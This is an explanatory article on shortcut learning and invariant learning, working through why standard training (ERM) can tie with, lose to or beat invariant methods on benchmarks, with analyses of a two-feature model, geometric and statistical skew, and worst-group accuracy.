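# When standard training generalises despite a shortcut in the data, and what that means for benchmarks of invariant learning

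## What it means for a shortcut to be present, used and harmful

The labelled examples used to train a machine-learning classifier usually contain several patterns that each predict most of the labels correctly. Some are part of the task, while others are accidents of how people collected the data and may not hold in data from elsewhere. Invariant learning is a family of training methods meant to steer models away from the accidental patterns, but ordinary training often does about as well on benchmarks. How to interpret that result depends on whether an accidental pattern was present in the training data, whether the model used it, and whether using it hurt the model's performance on the test.

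*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Nothing in training discouraged this, because it gave reasonably good predictions within the original hospitals.

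### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

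This is a thought experiment; Arjovsky and colleagues did not train such a classifier. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran an existing commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for one seaside photograph included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

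The landscape in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data through a relation that may not hold elsewhere. The animal's shape is a stable feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in the training and test data. Many papers call stable features invariant or core.

The term "shortcut" is used in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues apply it mainly to the decision rule a model learns, and call the feature in the data a "shortcut opportunity". *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that a spurious feature carry information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and that it carry none at deployment. This would exclude the landscape in the cow example, at least if shape fully determines the label, because the grass then adds no information once the shape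 is known. But a network can still rely on the grass. The looser definition, which requires only that the shortcut predict the label, includes such cases.

### What standard training minimises and what invariant learning adds

Suppose the photographs come from two countries. Arjovsky and colleagues use the word environment for data collected under one set of conditions, such as the photographs from one country (other papers say domain). In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture, and 90% in the other.

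Standard training ignores the border between the two. It pools all the photographs and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a procedure that goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of photographs in the pool, and $f$ any model the network can represent. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The country of origin does not appear in the formula. Suppose both countries supply the same number of pictures, half of cows and half of camels, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. Then "green means cow" is right for 85% of the pool, and the difference between the two countries' rates, 80% and 90%, is lost in the average. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common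 practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets because it also destroys information about what changes between sources.

Invariant learning keeps the two countries' data separate and adds a second requirement. The average loss should be low, and the features the model uses should have the same relation to the label in every training environment. In the example above, 80% of the green pictures in one country show cows and 90% in the other, so a model that uses only the landscape would need a different probability for each country, while a model that uses the animal's shape can apply one rule to both. Arjovsky and colleagues' method adds a penalty to the average loss for violating this requirement. Other methods measure agreement between environments differently. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), for instance, compares the distributions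 of their losses.

Invariant learning assumes that relations which hold steady across the training environments will also hold in new ones. It also needs the shortcut to vary between the training environments. If exactly 85% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, the invariance requirement would not exclude the landscape, because its relation to the label would be as stable as that of the cow's shape.

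The formula also does not imply that ERM will rely on the grass. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), Arjovsky points out that the animal's shape predicts the label perfectly, while the green background predicts it imperfectly. With unlimited data, minimising the average loss in a single environment would therefore favour the shape, provided that environment contained enough of the possible variety. He is concerned about limited data and networks with more parameters than examples.

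*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns that worry into a small synthetic test. The numbers representing the animal determine the label, but they are a hundred times smaller in scale than those representing the background, so a linear model needs large weights to classify by the animal alone. The animal has higher predictivity (it predicts the training label better), but the background has greater ease of extraction (a model learns to use it more readily). Which of the two a model relies on has to be tested, and can differ between models.

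### Presence, use and harm

The statement "the data contain a spurious correlation" is often used to mean that the shortcut is present in training, that the model uses it, and that using it will hurt the model's test performance. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, argues that these three claims need not all be true at once. They are about different things, and establishing each one requires different observations.

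Whether a shortcut is present depends on the training data. If someone has recorded the landscape in each picture, one can count whether cows appear on grass more often than camels do. Without such records, one can blank out the animals, train a classifier on what remains, and test whether it beats chance on new pictures from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues recommend baselines of this sort, which succeed without the features the task is supposed to need. One of their examples is a model that answers questions about a film without receiving the film.

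But a given model may be unable to use a shortcut that is present in the data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) mentions a model that processes only greyscale images and is trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label. The model cannot exploit this correlation because it cannot detect colour.

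Whether a shortcut is used depends on the trained model, and ordinary test accuracy cannot establish it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two, and the moons are also smaller. A model could classify the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position, and any of these rules would pass a test on new pictures from the same distribution (an in-distribution, or ID, test). Distinguishing between the rules requires out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures, which come from a different distribution. The shortcuts a model can use also depend on its architecture. A fully connected network can classify by position, but a convolutional network's design would prevent it from doing so.

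To establish use, someone has to intervene. Cut the cow out of the pasture, paste it onto sand, leave the animal exactly as it was, and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model uses the landscape. (Pasting leaves edges, so a careful experimenter would also paste the cow onto a second pasture, to check that the edges alone do not change the answer.)

Edits of this kind are laborious, so *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, first uses a quicker screen to decide whether to make them. Applied to the animal example, the screen counts how often the model calls camels on grass cows and compares that rate with the rate for camels without grass. A one-sided significance test then determines whether the excess justifies making the edits. The screen provides weaker evidence than the edits because images of camels on grass may also differ in other ways. The camels may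 be in zoos or behind fences, or different photographers may have taken the pictures, and any of these differences could mislead a model that does not use grass.

A model can also use a shortcut to different degrees. It may give the background some weight while the shape still determines every label. Swapping the background then changes the model's confidence but not its labels. Li calls this shortcut attraction and distinguishes it from an actual switch to the shortcut rule. Accuracy depends only on the labels, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy will miss shortcut attraction.

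A shift between training and test data is harmful if following the shortcut then causes more errors than following the stable feature. In a set of blurred animal photographs, suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the landscape gives it 95% of the time in training. If the landscape is right for 92% of the test pictures, the shortcut has weakened, but a model that follows it still makes fewer mistakes than one that follows shape. If the landscape is right for only 70%, the model that follows it makes more mistakes, and at 30% it does worse than a coin flip.

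To show that a shortcut is harmful, we need to score both the shortcut and the stable rule on the test set. This requires a record of the landscape in each test picture and a stand-in for the stable rule, such as a classifier that sees the animals with their backgrounds removed. A drop in accuracy at a new location is poor evidence of harm by itself, because the new pictures can be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Beery and colleagues list bad lighting, motion blur and animals half hidden by bushes among the difficulties of wildlife photographs.

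Which shifts deserve attention depends partly on what the model is for. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) collects definitions and finds that many depend on whether a correlation generalises, but leave open how far it has to. A correlation that holds in another city may still fail on another continent. Grass is a good cue for recognising cows if the model will only be used on a farm where the cows never leave the pasture.

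### How a benchmark tests for all this

Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. For invariant learning, the dataset needs training data from more than one environment or group, and a test that weights them differently or adds new ones.

In domain generalisation, a model is tested on an environment it has never seen. Researchers usually train on all environments except one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment. Beery and colleagues built a dataset for this kind of test from twenty wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes and each location can serve as an environment. They drew nine locations at random for testing and one for validation, and trained on pictures from the other ten. From those ten, they held out the pictures taken on odd days, so that they could compare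 results at familiar and unfamiliar locations.

The other design, used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), forms one group for each combination of label and shortcut value. The paper's Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

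The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. An average would hide poor accuracy in a small group. If 95 of every 100 cows and camels stand in their usual landscape, the rule "green means cow" scores 95% on average but 0% on cows that stand on sand. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the metric as a guide to performance when the test distribution is weighted heavily towards the hardest group. A low score is only indirect evidence that a model uses the shortcut, because the worst group is often also rare in training and the score may partly reflect a shortage of examples.

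These designs pose different challenges. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that Waterbirds contains a shortcut but no unseen environment, while the test images in the land-use benchmark FMOW come from later years than its training images but do not reverse the correlations found in training. A test set can therefore differ from the training data in many ways without including images that break a shortcut, such as a cow on a beach.

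The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which simply pools the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the aim of domain generalisation as predicting well on distributions unlike those seen in training. A method that needs environment labels and an extra term in its objective should do this better than ERM. Bell and colleagues therefore ask that ERM do markedly worse on some groups than on others, and that the benchmark give different methods different scores, a property called discriminative power.

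### The trouble with a tie

Suppose ERM and an invariant-learning method both score 90% on the shifted test set. Perhaps neither model uses the landscape, because the cow's shape was easy enough to learn that ERM had no fault for the other method to correct. Perhaps both rely on the landscape and still score well because most of the test cows stand on grass. Or perhaps ERM relies on the landscape and the other method on the shape, and the shift is just mild enough that they make equally many mistakes. The models would behave quite differently across these cases if the cows were on a beach, despite having the same test scores.

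In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular test sets lack the shifts that would make a shortcut harmful, and so fail to evaluate the robustness they are meant to evaluate. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. A tie on a benchmark supports that assumption only if the shift was harmful, and even then someone has to edit the pictures to check whether the models ignored the grass or all failed.

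## A two-feature model in which standard training ties, loses or wins

It is hard to tell which kind of tie a benchmark of real photographs has produced, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the animal's shape and the landscape are. Li's May 2026 preprint, which separates presence, use and harm, replaces each photograph with two numbers, each +1 or −1. A few lines of arithmetic then give the error of any classifier and the conditions under which standard training ties with an ideal invariant method, loses to it or beats it.

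### Two features and two rules

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, say +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The input consists of a stable feature $Z$ and a shortcut $S$. In the animal example, $Z$ stands for the animal that the outline suggests and $S$ for the animal that the landscape suggests. Each agrees with the label only some of the time:

$$P(Z=Y)=\frac{1+\gamma}{2},\qquad P(S=Y)=\frac{1+\rho_e}{2}$$

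The number $\gamma$ is the same in every environment, while $\rho_e$ depends on the environment $e$. Both are correlations with the label, so a feature with a value of 1 is always right, one with 0 is no better than a coin flip, and one with −1 is always wrong. In the example with two countries, where the landscape was right for 80% of the pictures in one and 90% in the other, $\rho$ is 0.6 and 0.8. Li also assumes that the two features' errors are independent, so the outline is equally likely to be misleading whether or not the landscape is.

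The simplest classifiers use one feature and ignore the other. The stable rule predicts $Z$, and is wrong whenever $Z$ differs from the label, which happens with probability $1-(1+\gamma)/2=(1-\gamma)/2$ in every environment. The shortcut rule predicts $S$ and is wrong with probability $(1-\rho_e)/2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the extra error that comes from following the shortcut:

$$\frac{1-\rho_e}{2}-\frac{1-\gamma}{2}=\frac{\gamma-\rho_e}{2}$$

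The shortcut rule is therefore better when $\rho_e$ is above $\gamma$ and worse when $\rho_e$ is below $\gamma$. If $\rho_e$ is negative, the shortcut rule does worse than a coin flip. The better rule can differ between the training data and the test data, so each needs its own comparison.

### Why ERM switches to the shortcut

ERM can combine these two rules. Li's classifier computes a score, $w_Z Z + w_S S$, and predicts its sign. When both weights are positive, the prediction follows both features if they agree and the feature with the larger weight if they disagree.

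Training minimises the average logistic loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the margin, the label times the score. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows. Li adds a ridge penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_Z^2+w_S^2)$ with $\lambda>0$, to keep the weights from growing without limit. Because ERM pools the environments, only the average training value of $\rho$, written $\bar\rho$, affects the result. For example, two environments at 0.6 and 1.0 give the same classifier as two at 0.8.

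To see which weight is larger, take any pair of weights and swap them. The penalty stays the same. So does the score of every example on which both features are right or both are wrong. The swap matters only where exactly one feature is right. If that feature is $Z$, the margin was $w_Z-w_S$ and becomes $w_S-w_Z$, and if it is $S$, the reverse happens. The logistic loss has the convenient property that $\ell(-t)=\ell(t)+t$, so reversing a margin of $t$ adds exactly $t$ to the loss. The share of examples on which only $Z$ is right, minus the share on which only $S$ is right, is $(\gamma-\bar\rho)/2$. Putting these together gives Li's coordinate-swap identity, in which $L$ is the average training loss:

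$$L(w_Z,w_S)-L(w_S,w_Z)=\frac{\bar\rho-\gamma}{2}\,(w_Z-w_S)$$

Suppose $\bar\rho > \gamma$. If a classifier has $w_Z > w_S$, the right-hand side is positive, so swapping the weights lowers the loss and the classifier cannot be the minimum. Equal weights cannot be the minimum either, because slightly raising $w_S$ and lowering $w_Z$ by the same amount still reduces the loss. The minimum therefore has $w_S > w_Z$, which settles the inputs where the features disagree. Li also shows that the two weights have a positive sum, which settles the inputs where the features agree. The trained classifier thus gives the same answer as the shortcut rule on all four possible inputs.

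If $\bar\rho$ is positive but below $\gamma$, the argument reverses and the classifier follows the stable feature. The switch happens at $\bar\rho=\gamma$ for any positive penalty strength.

With $\gamma=0.55$ and $\bar\rho=0.80$, the values Li uses in simulations, the stable feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. In 10,000 training examples, we should expect about 2,025 where only the shortcut is right and 775 where only the stable feature is. Anyone who sees only the pooled data therefore does better to follow the shortcut when the two disagree. Learning the shortcut is not a failure of the optimiser here, and more data from the same sources would only strengthen the evidence for it.

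With few examples the choice is less certain. If ERM picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer mistakes on $n$ training examples, Li proves that it picks the shortcut rule with probability at least $1-\exp(-n(\bar\rho-\gamma)^2/8)$. For the gap of 0.25 in this example, this bound is about 99% with 600 examples. A gap of 0.05 would need 25 times as many examples for the same bound. So near the threshold, a benchmark with a small training set might show ERM tying with an invariant method in one run and losing to it in the next.

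### One trained classifier on several test sets

An ideal invariant method, one that always returns the stable rule, errs on 22.5% of examples in every environment when $\gamma$ is 0.55. ERM's error, by contrast, depends on the training data, which determine the rule it follows. If that rule is the shortcut, its error also depends on the test data.

| Average training ρ | Test ρ | ERM error | Stable-rule error | Result for ERM |
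|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% | Loses, worse than chance |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 30% | 22.5% | Loses |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 22.5% | 22.5% | Ties |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% | Wins |
| 0.40 | Any value | 22.5% | 22.5% | Ties |

The first four rows describe a single trained classifier on different test sets. At a test $\rho$ of −0.30, the shortcut is right 35% of the time, so ERM loses by 42.5 percentage points. At 0.70, the shortcut is weaker than in training but still more reliable than the stable feature, so ERM wins by 7.5 points. A benchmark built on this test set would rank ERM above a perfect invariant method. Li's simulations at test values of −0.30 and 0.70, with 1,400 repetitions at each of fifteen training-set sizes between 20 and 600, gave the same two outcomes.

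ERM's error rises from 10% in training to 15% on the test set where it wins, while the stable rule's error stays the same. A benchmark that scores methods by how much accuracy they lose between training and test would therefore put the invariant method first, but one that scores them by test accuracy would put ERM first. Worst-group accuracy would also put the invariant method first, because ERM gets none of the test examples with a misleading shortcut right and the stable rule gets 77.5%. ERM's higher test accuracy is a real advantage if the deployed system will meet environments like this one, but it does not show that ERM has avoided the shortcut.

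Averaging over test environments can hide a failure in the same way. If six environments have a $\rho$ of 0.70 and a seventh has −0.30, ERM's average error is 22.1%, slightly below the stable rule's 22.5%, even though ERM misclassifies nearly two thirds of the examples in the seventh environment.

The two ties in the table have different causes. When training $\rho$ is 0.80 and test $\rho$ is 0.55, the two classifiers make the same number of mistakes but disagree on about 35% of the test set. The tie would disappear at any other value of test $\rho$. When training $\rho$ is 0.40, ERM follows the stable feature and gives the same labels as the ideal invariant method on every input, so their accuracies are equal at every test $\rho$, even if the shortcut is completely reversed. A benchmark designer would have to change the training data to see a difference.

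ERM still uses the shortcut in this second kind of tie. With a negligible ridge penalty, its confidence in the label indicated by the stable feature is about 89% when the shortcut agrees and about 60% when it disagrees. This is the shortcut attraction described earlier.

A measure that takes confidence into account can detect it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, had already studied the same pair of features, as an abstract version of Colored MNIST. In one of their cases $\gamma$ is 0.8, the two training environments have $\rho$ at 0.6 and 0.5, and the test environment has it at −0.8. The average training $\rho$ is well below $\gamma$, and ERM and the invariant predictor assign the same labels to all four inputs. But Kamath and colleagues report a squared loss on the test environment of 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant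 predictor. (Recomputing ERM's loss from the predictions they print gives 0.30, which does not affect the ranking.)

The ideal invariant method can perform differently from the version used in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical algorithm approximates a restricted, linear form of their method. When Kamath and colleagues solved that linear form for the same environments, it relied on the shortcut more than ERM did, and its test loss was 0.38, worse than ERM's. An invariant method that ties with ERM or loses to it on a real benchmark may therefore have failed to find the stable rule.

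### When the stable feature is always right

If $\gamma$ is 1, the stable feature determines the label. No average training $\rho$ below 1 can exceed it, so ERM should never switch. Li's theorem for this noiseless case confirms that, and adds that the shortcut still receives positive weight. For any $\bar\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any positive ridge penalty, the trained weights satisfy

$$0<w_S<w_Z$$

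and the classifier makes no errors in any environment.

Training gives weight to a shortcut it does not need because the logistic loss on an example keeps falling as its margin grows, even after the example is classified correctly. Starting from $w_S=0$, a small positive shortcut weight increases the margin of every example on which the shortcut is right and reduces the margin of every example on which it is wrong. The shortcut is right on more examples than it is wrong, so the average loss falls.

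The shortcut weight $w_S$ nevertheless stays below the stable weight $w_Z$. Examples with a misleading shortcut have a margin of $w_Z-w_S$, which would be zero if the weights were equal. Raising $w_Z$ slightly and lowering $w_S$ by the same amount would then reduce the loss on these examples. It would not affect the other examples, whose margin is $w_Z+w_S$, and it would hardly change the penalty. Even a small minority of misleading examples is therefore enough to keep $w_Z$ above $w_S$. If $\bar\rho$ were exactly 1, there would be no such examples, the weights would be equal, and the score would be zero whenever the features disagreed.

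With a training $\rho$ of 0.80 and a penalty strength of $\lambda=0.1$, Li's equations give weights of about 1.36 for the stable feature and 0.69 for the shortcut. The classifier is 89% confident when the shortcut agrees with the label and 66% confident when it does not. Reversing the shortcut in every test picture would leave accuracy at 100%.

The ridge penalty has a small role in this proof, which is to ensure that some finite set of weights minimises the loss. Without it, multiplying all the weights of a perfect classifier by ten would always reduce the loss.

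### How far the model carries over

Li presents the simulations as checks on the theorems, not as benchmark evidence. The proofs are short enough to follow by hand, so the doubt is whether real data resemble the model, which has two binary features of equal size, a linear score and independent errors.

The two features' errors are probably not independent in photographs, since motion blur can obscure the animal and the landscape together, but the threshold does not depend on independence. However the errors overlap, the share of examples on which only $Z$ is right minus the share on which only $S$ is right equals the difference between the two features' accuracies, and the swap argument uses only that fact. The overlap does affect how much the shortcut adds. With independent errors, the landscape provides information about the label even after the outline is known.

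*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the shortcut provides no information about the label beyond what the stable part of the input provides. It measures reliance on the shortcut by replacing the stable part with an unrelated one, such as a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. Without a ridge penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, the average reliance is zero. With a penalty it generally is not, and the penalty that gives the lowest ID test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance. The strength of regularisation does not change the threshold in Li's model, but it can matter a good deal when features have many dimensions and unequal variances.

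The relative noise of the two features also matters in other settings. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) analyses a two-layer linear network that predicts a continuous label. The lowest training loss comes from a mixture of the features, with less weight on the noisier one. If the stable feature has three times the noise variance of the shortcut, it gets a quarter of the weight. The weights change gradually with the noise because the network predicts a number rather than one of two labels. Ye and colleagues also trained networks on image data, then refitted the last layer without the shortcut's help. ERM training had improved the underlying features when the stable feature was less noisy than the shortcut, and had made them worse when it was noisier. This is some evidence that relative noise matters outside toy models, although it concerns what a network can recover after refitting,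 not which label it gives beforehand.

Using a linear score also means assuming that both features are equally simple to read. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a stable feature that depends on whether two inputs match, which no linear score can express. The paper proves that a small network first learns a shortcut that depends on only one input.

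The proof also assumes that the two features are the same size, which is easier to overlook. If the shortcut took the values +10 and −10, a weight one tenth as large would have the same effect on the score and incur one hundredth of the ridge penalty. Swapping the weights would no longer leave the penalty unchanged, so the proof would fail. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested a shortcut of this size alongside a stable feature that was always right and 298 inputs of pure noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut was right about 90% of the time, then tested it on data in which the shortcut was right about 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, using the noise to fit those on which the shortcut was wrong, but it classified fewer than 40%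 of the test examples correctly.

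## Tasks where the stable feature fully determines the label

In the last of those experiments, ERM failed even though the stable feature predicted the label correctly on every example. Given such a feature, the shortcut adds no information about the label, and a classifier can drive its loss to zero without it. Many image tasks come close to meeting this condition. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label regardless of the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that models classify as blond or not blond, hair colour determines the label. Yet ERM often does badly on rare combinations of label and shortcut in both datasets.

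Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for failures in tasks where neither of two familiar explanations applies. The first is that the stable feature is noisy, as in the previous section. The second is that the stable feature is too complicated, so the model learns a simpler shortcut that is also always right.

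### What makes a task easy

They call a task easy to learn if it meets five constraints:

1. The stable feature predicts the label perfectly in every environment.
2. The stable feature has the same distribution in every environment.
3. Among examples with the same label, the shortcut and the stable feature are independent. Knowing that a cow stands on grass gives no clue to the shape of that particular cow.
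4. The shortcut takes only two values in training, $+B$ and $-B$.
5. The two features occupy separate inputs, so the model does not have to disentangle them.

Each constraint rules out some other reason for failure. Without the second, for instance, the test pictures could show camels half hidden behind a wall. Nagarajan and colleagues showed what can happen without the fifth, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew a line through the last colour channel of every picture, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A convolutional network's accuracy fell by at least about 27%. That channel also contained a faint copy of the photograph, which the network had learned to use. When they removed the copy and left only the line, changing the brightness did not reduce accuracy.

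The simplest easy task is the noiseless two-feature model again, except that the shortcut can be any size. Its data consist of four distinct points, two for each label. When a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, ERM without a penalty gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. For the four points, those weights must satisfy

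$$w_Z + B\,w_S \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_Z - B\,w_S \ge 1$$

The first condition comes from the majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and the second from the minority examples, where it disagrees. Any nonzero $w_S$ requires $w_Z$ to be above 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are $w_Z=1$ and $w_S=0$. This solution is the same whether the shortcut is right 51% or 99% of the time, as long as the training set includes some minority examples.

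The max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut in the abstract version of the cow and camel problem. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failures of ERM in other easy tasks to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

In the four-point task, all cows are identical, but real examples of a class vary. Nagarajan and colleagues converted handwritten digits into 50,000 random features and fitted max-margin classifiers to samples of different sizes. Larger samples required larger weights. The researchers suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult digits, but they do not prove that it must happen.

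This means that small weights are enough to fit a small minority. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the stable inputs that give every example a margin of 1. Let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that give every minority example a margin of 1 without misclassifying any majority example. Ignoring the shortcut then requires a squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) of $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert^2$.

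The alternative is to give the shortcut a weight of $1/B$, which by itself provides the majority with a margin of 1. The shortcut now contributes −1 to the margin of each minority example, so the stable inputs have to contribute 2, and doubling $w_{\text{min}}$ achieves that. The squared norm of this solution is

$$\frac{1}{B^2}+4\,\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2$$

If the minority is small enough, this is far below $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert^2$, and a classifier that ignores the shortcut cannot be the max-margin one. Geometric skew is the gap between the two norms. Writing $\kappa$ for $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert/\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and setting $B=1$, the informal version of the theorem bounds the shortcut's weight from both sides:

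$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\; w_S \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}-1$$

With $\kappa=0.04$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut would reduce a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the upper bound on this weight falls to zero, so the shortcut's effect on the classifier's output disappears.

The effect can be large on ordinary tabular data. Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset that predicts obesity from height, weight and habits, and selected training examples so that use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A max-margin classifier trained on these examples was right on 99.5% of test examples where public transport use matched the label and on 57.2% of those where it did not. The same kind of classifier made no test errors when trained on the original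 data, where public transport use was almost uncorrelated with the label.

Their coloured-line experiment tests the same problem in a neural network. They drew lines through the CIFAR-10 photographs in ten colour patterns, one assigned to each class. In training, half the pictures had the pattern of their own class and the other half had one of the remaining nine at random. The objects were still recognisable, but the accuracy of a 20-layer convolutional network fell by roughly 10% or more on test data where pattern and class were uncorrelated.

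The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so it applies to this network only by analogy. Margins are hard to define for deep networks, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. With a fixed learning rate, the weights moved further when there was more data to fit, but the distance levelled off when the learning rate decayed. These results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it.

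In another example, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green independently of the label, so counting cats and dogs by colour would not reveal a shortcut. About one in a thousand pictures were green. When they tested on green pictures only, accuracy fell by at least about 20%. Their explanation is that subtracting one colour channel from the other gives a positive copy of the animal in blue pictures and a negative copy in green ones, so a classifier can use the difference on nearly all the training data and then fail on green pictures.

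### Statistical skew

Even where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it. The four-point task has no geometric skew, and its training can be solved exactly for the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. If $B=1$, the shortcut is right for a share $p$ of the examples and training starts from zero weights, then after time $t$

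$$w_Z+w_S=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_Z-w_S=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

The margins of the majority and the minority both grow without limit, but the gap between them approaches $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The shortcut's weight therefore levels off, while the stable feature's weight keeps growing logarithmically. For $p=0.9$, the shortcut's weight is 26% of the stable feature's weight at $t=100$, 13% at $t=10{,}000$ and 8% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

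The shortcut gets its weight early. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so each update follows the average correlation with the label, including the shortcut's. By the time the minority examples dominate the loss, the gradients have become small and the correction is slow. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a version of this for any easy task in which the stable inputs are distributed identically in the majority and the minority:

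$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\right)\;\le\;\frac{w_S\,B}{|w_{\text{inv}}\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right)$$

The middle term compares the shortcut's contribution to the score with that of the stable inputs. $\Omega$ and $O$ mean the bounds hold up to constant factors. Both bounds are zero at $p=0.5$, increase with $p$, and shrink only as fast as $1/\ln t$.

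In the four-point task, this slow convergence causes no errors because the minority's margin is positive from the start of training. At $t=10{,}000$, a misleading shortcut would have to be about eight times its training size to change a prediction. Statistical skew alone can therefore produce shortcut attraction without reducing accuracy, unless the shortcut is also stronger at test time.

To isolate the effect of statistical skew in a network, Nagarajan and colleagues made ten copies of each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, one with each of ten line patterns, which removed both skews. For a second training set, they added 405,000 duplicates of the pictures whose pattern matched their class. Duplicates don't change a max-margin classifier, so this added statistical skew but no geometric skew. The network trained on the second set was less robust to changes in the brightness of the lines or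 in how the lines related to the class.

For linear models on easy tasks, the theorems imply that reliance on the shortcut disappears once both skews are gone. The network trained on the set with neither skew was more robust, but not completely robust. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn, but do not identify them.

Repeating minority examples until the groups are equal in size removes statistical skew. It does not change geometric skew, because the number of distinct minority examples stays the same. A method that only reweights the data could therefore perform well on a benchmark with statistical skew but, when trained to convergence, gain nothing on one with geometric skew.

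### A large shortcut and enough noise to memorise the exceptions

Geometric skew needs a stable feature that varies from example to example. Puli and colleagues show that ERM can fail even when the stable feature is a single number equal to the label. Their input is

$$x=(B z,\; y,\; \delta)$$

where $y$ is the label, $z$ is a shortcut that matches it with probability $\rho$, and $\delta$ is a list of random numbers unrelated to either. In the experiment described earlier, where $B$ was 10, the model was right on about 90% of the majority test examples and only about 30% of the minority ones. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

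The size of the weights again explains this. Classifying by the stable feature alone needs a weight of 1, which gives a squared norm of 1. A shortcut feature ten times as large gives the majority the same margin with a weight of 0.1 and a squared norm of 0.01. The model can then fit the minority by memorising its noise.

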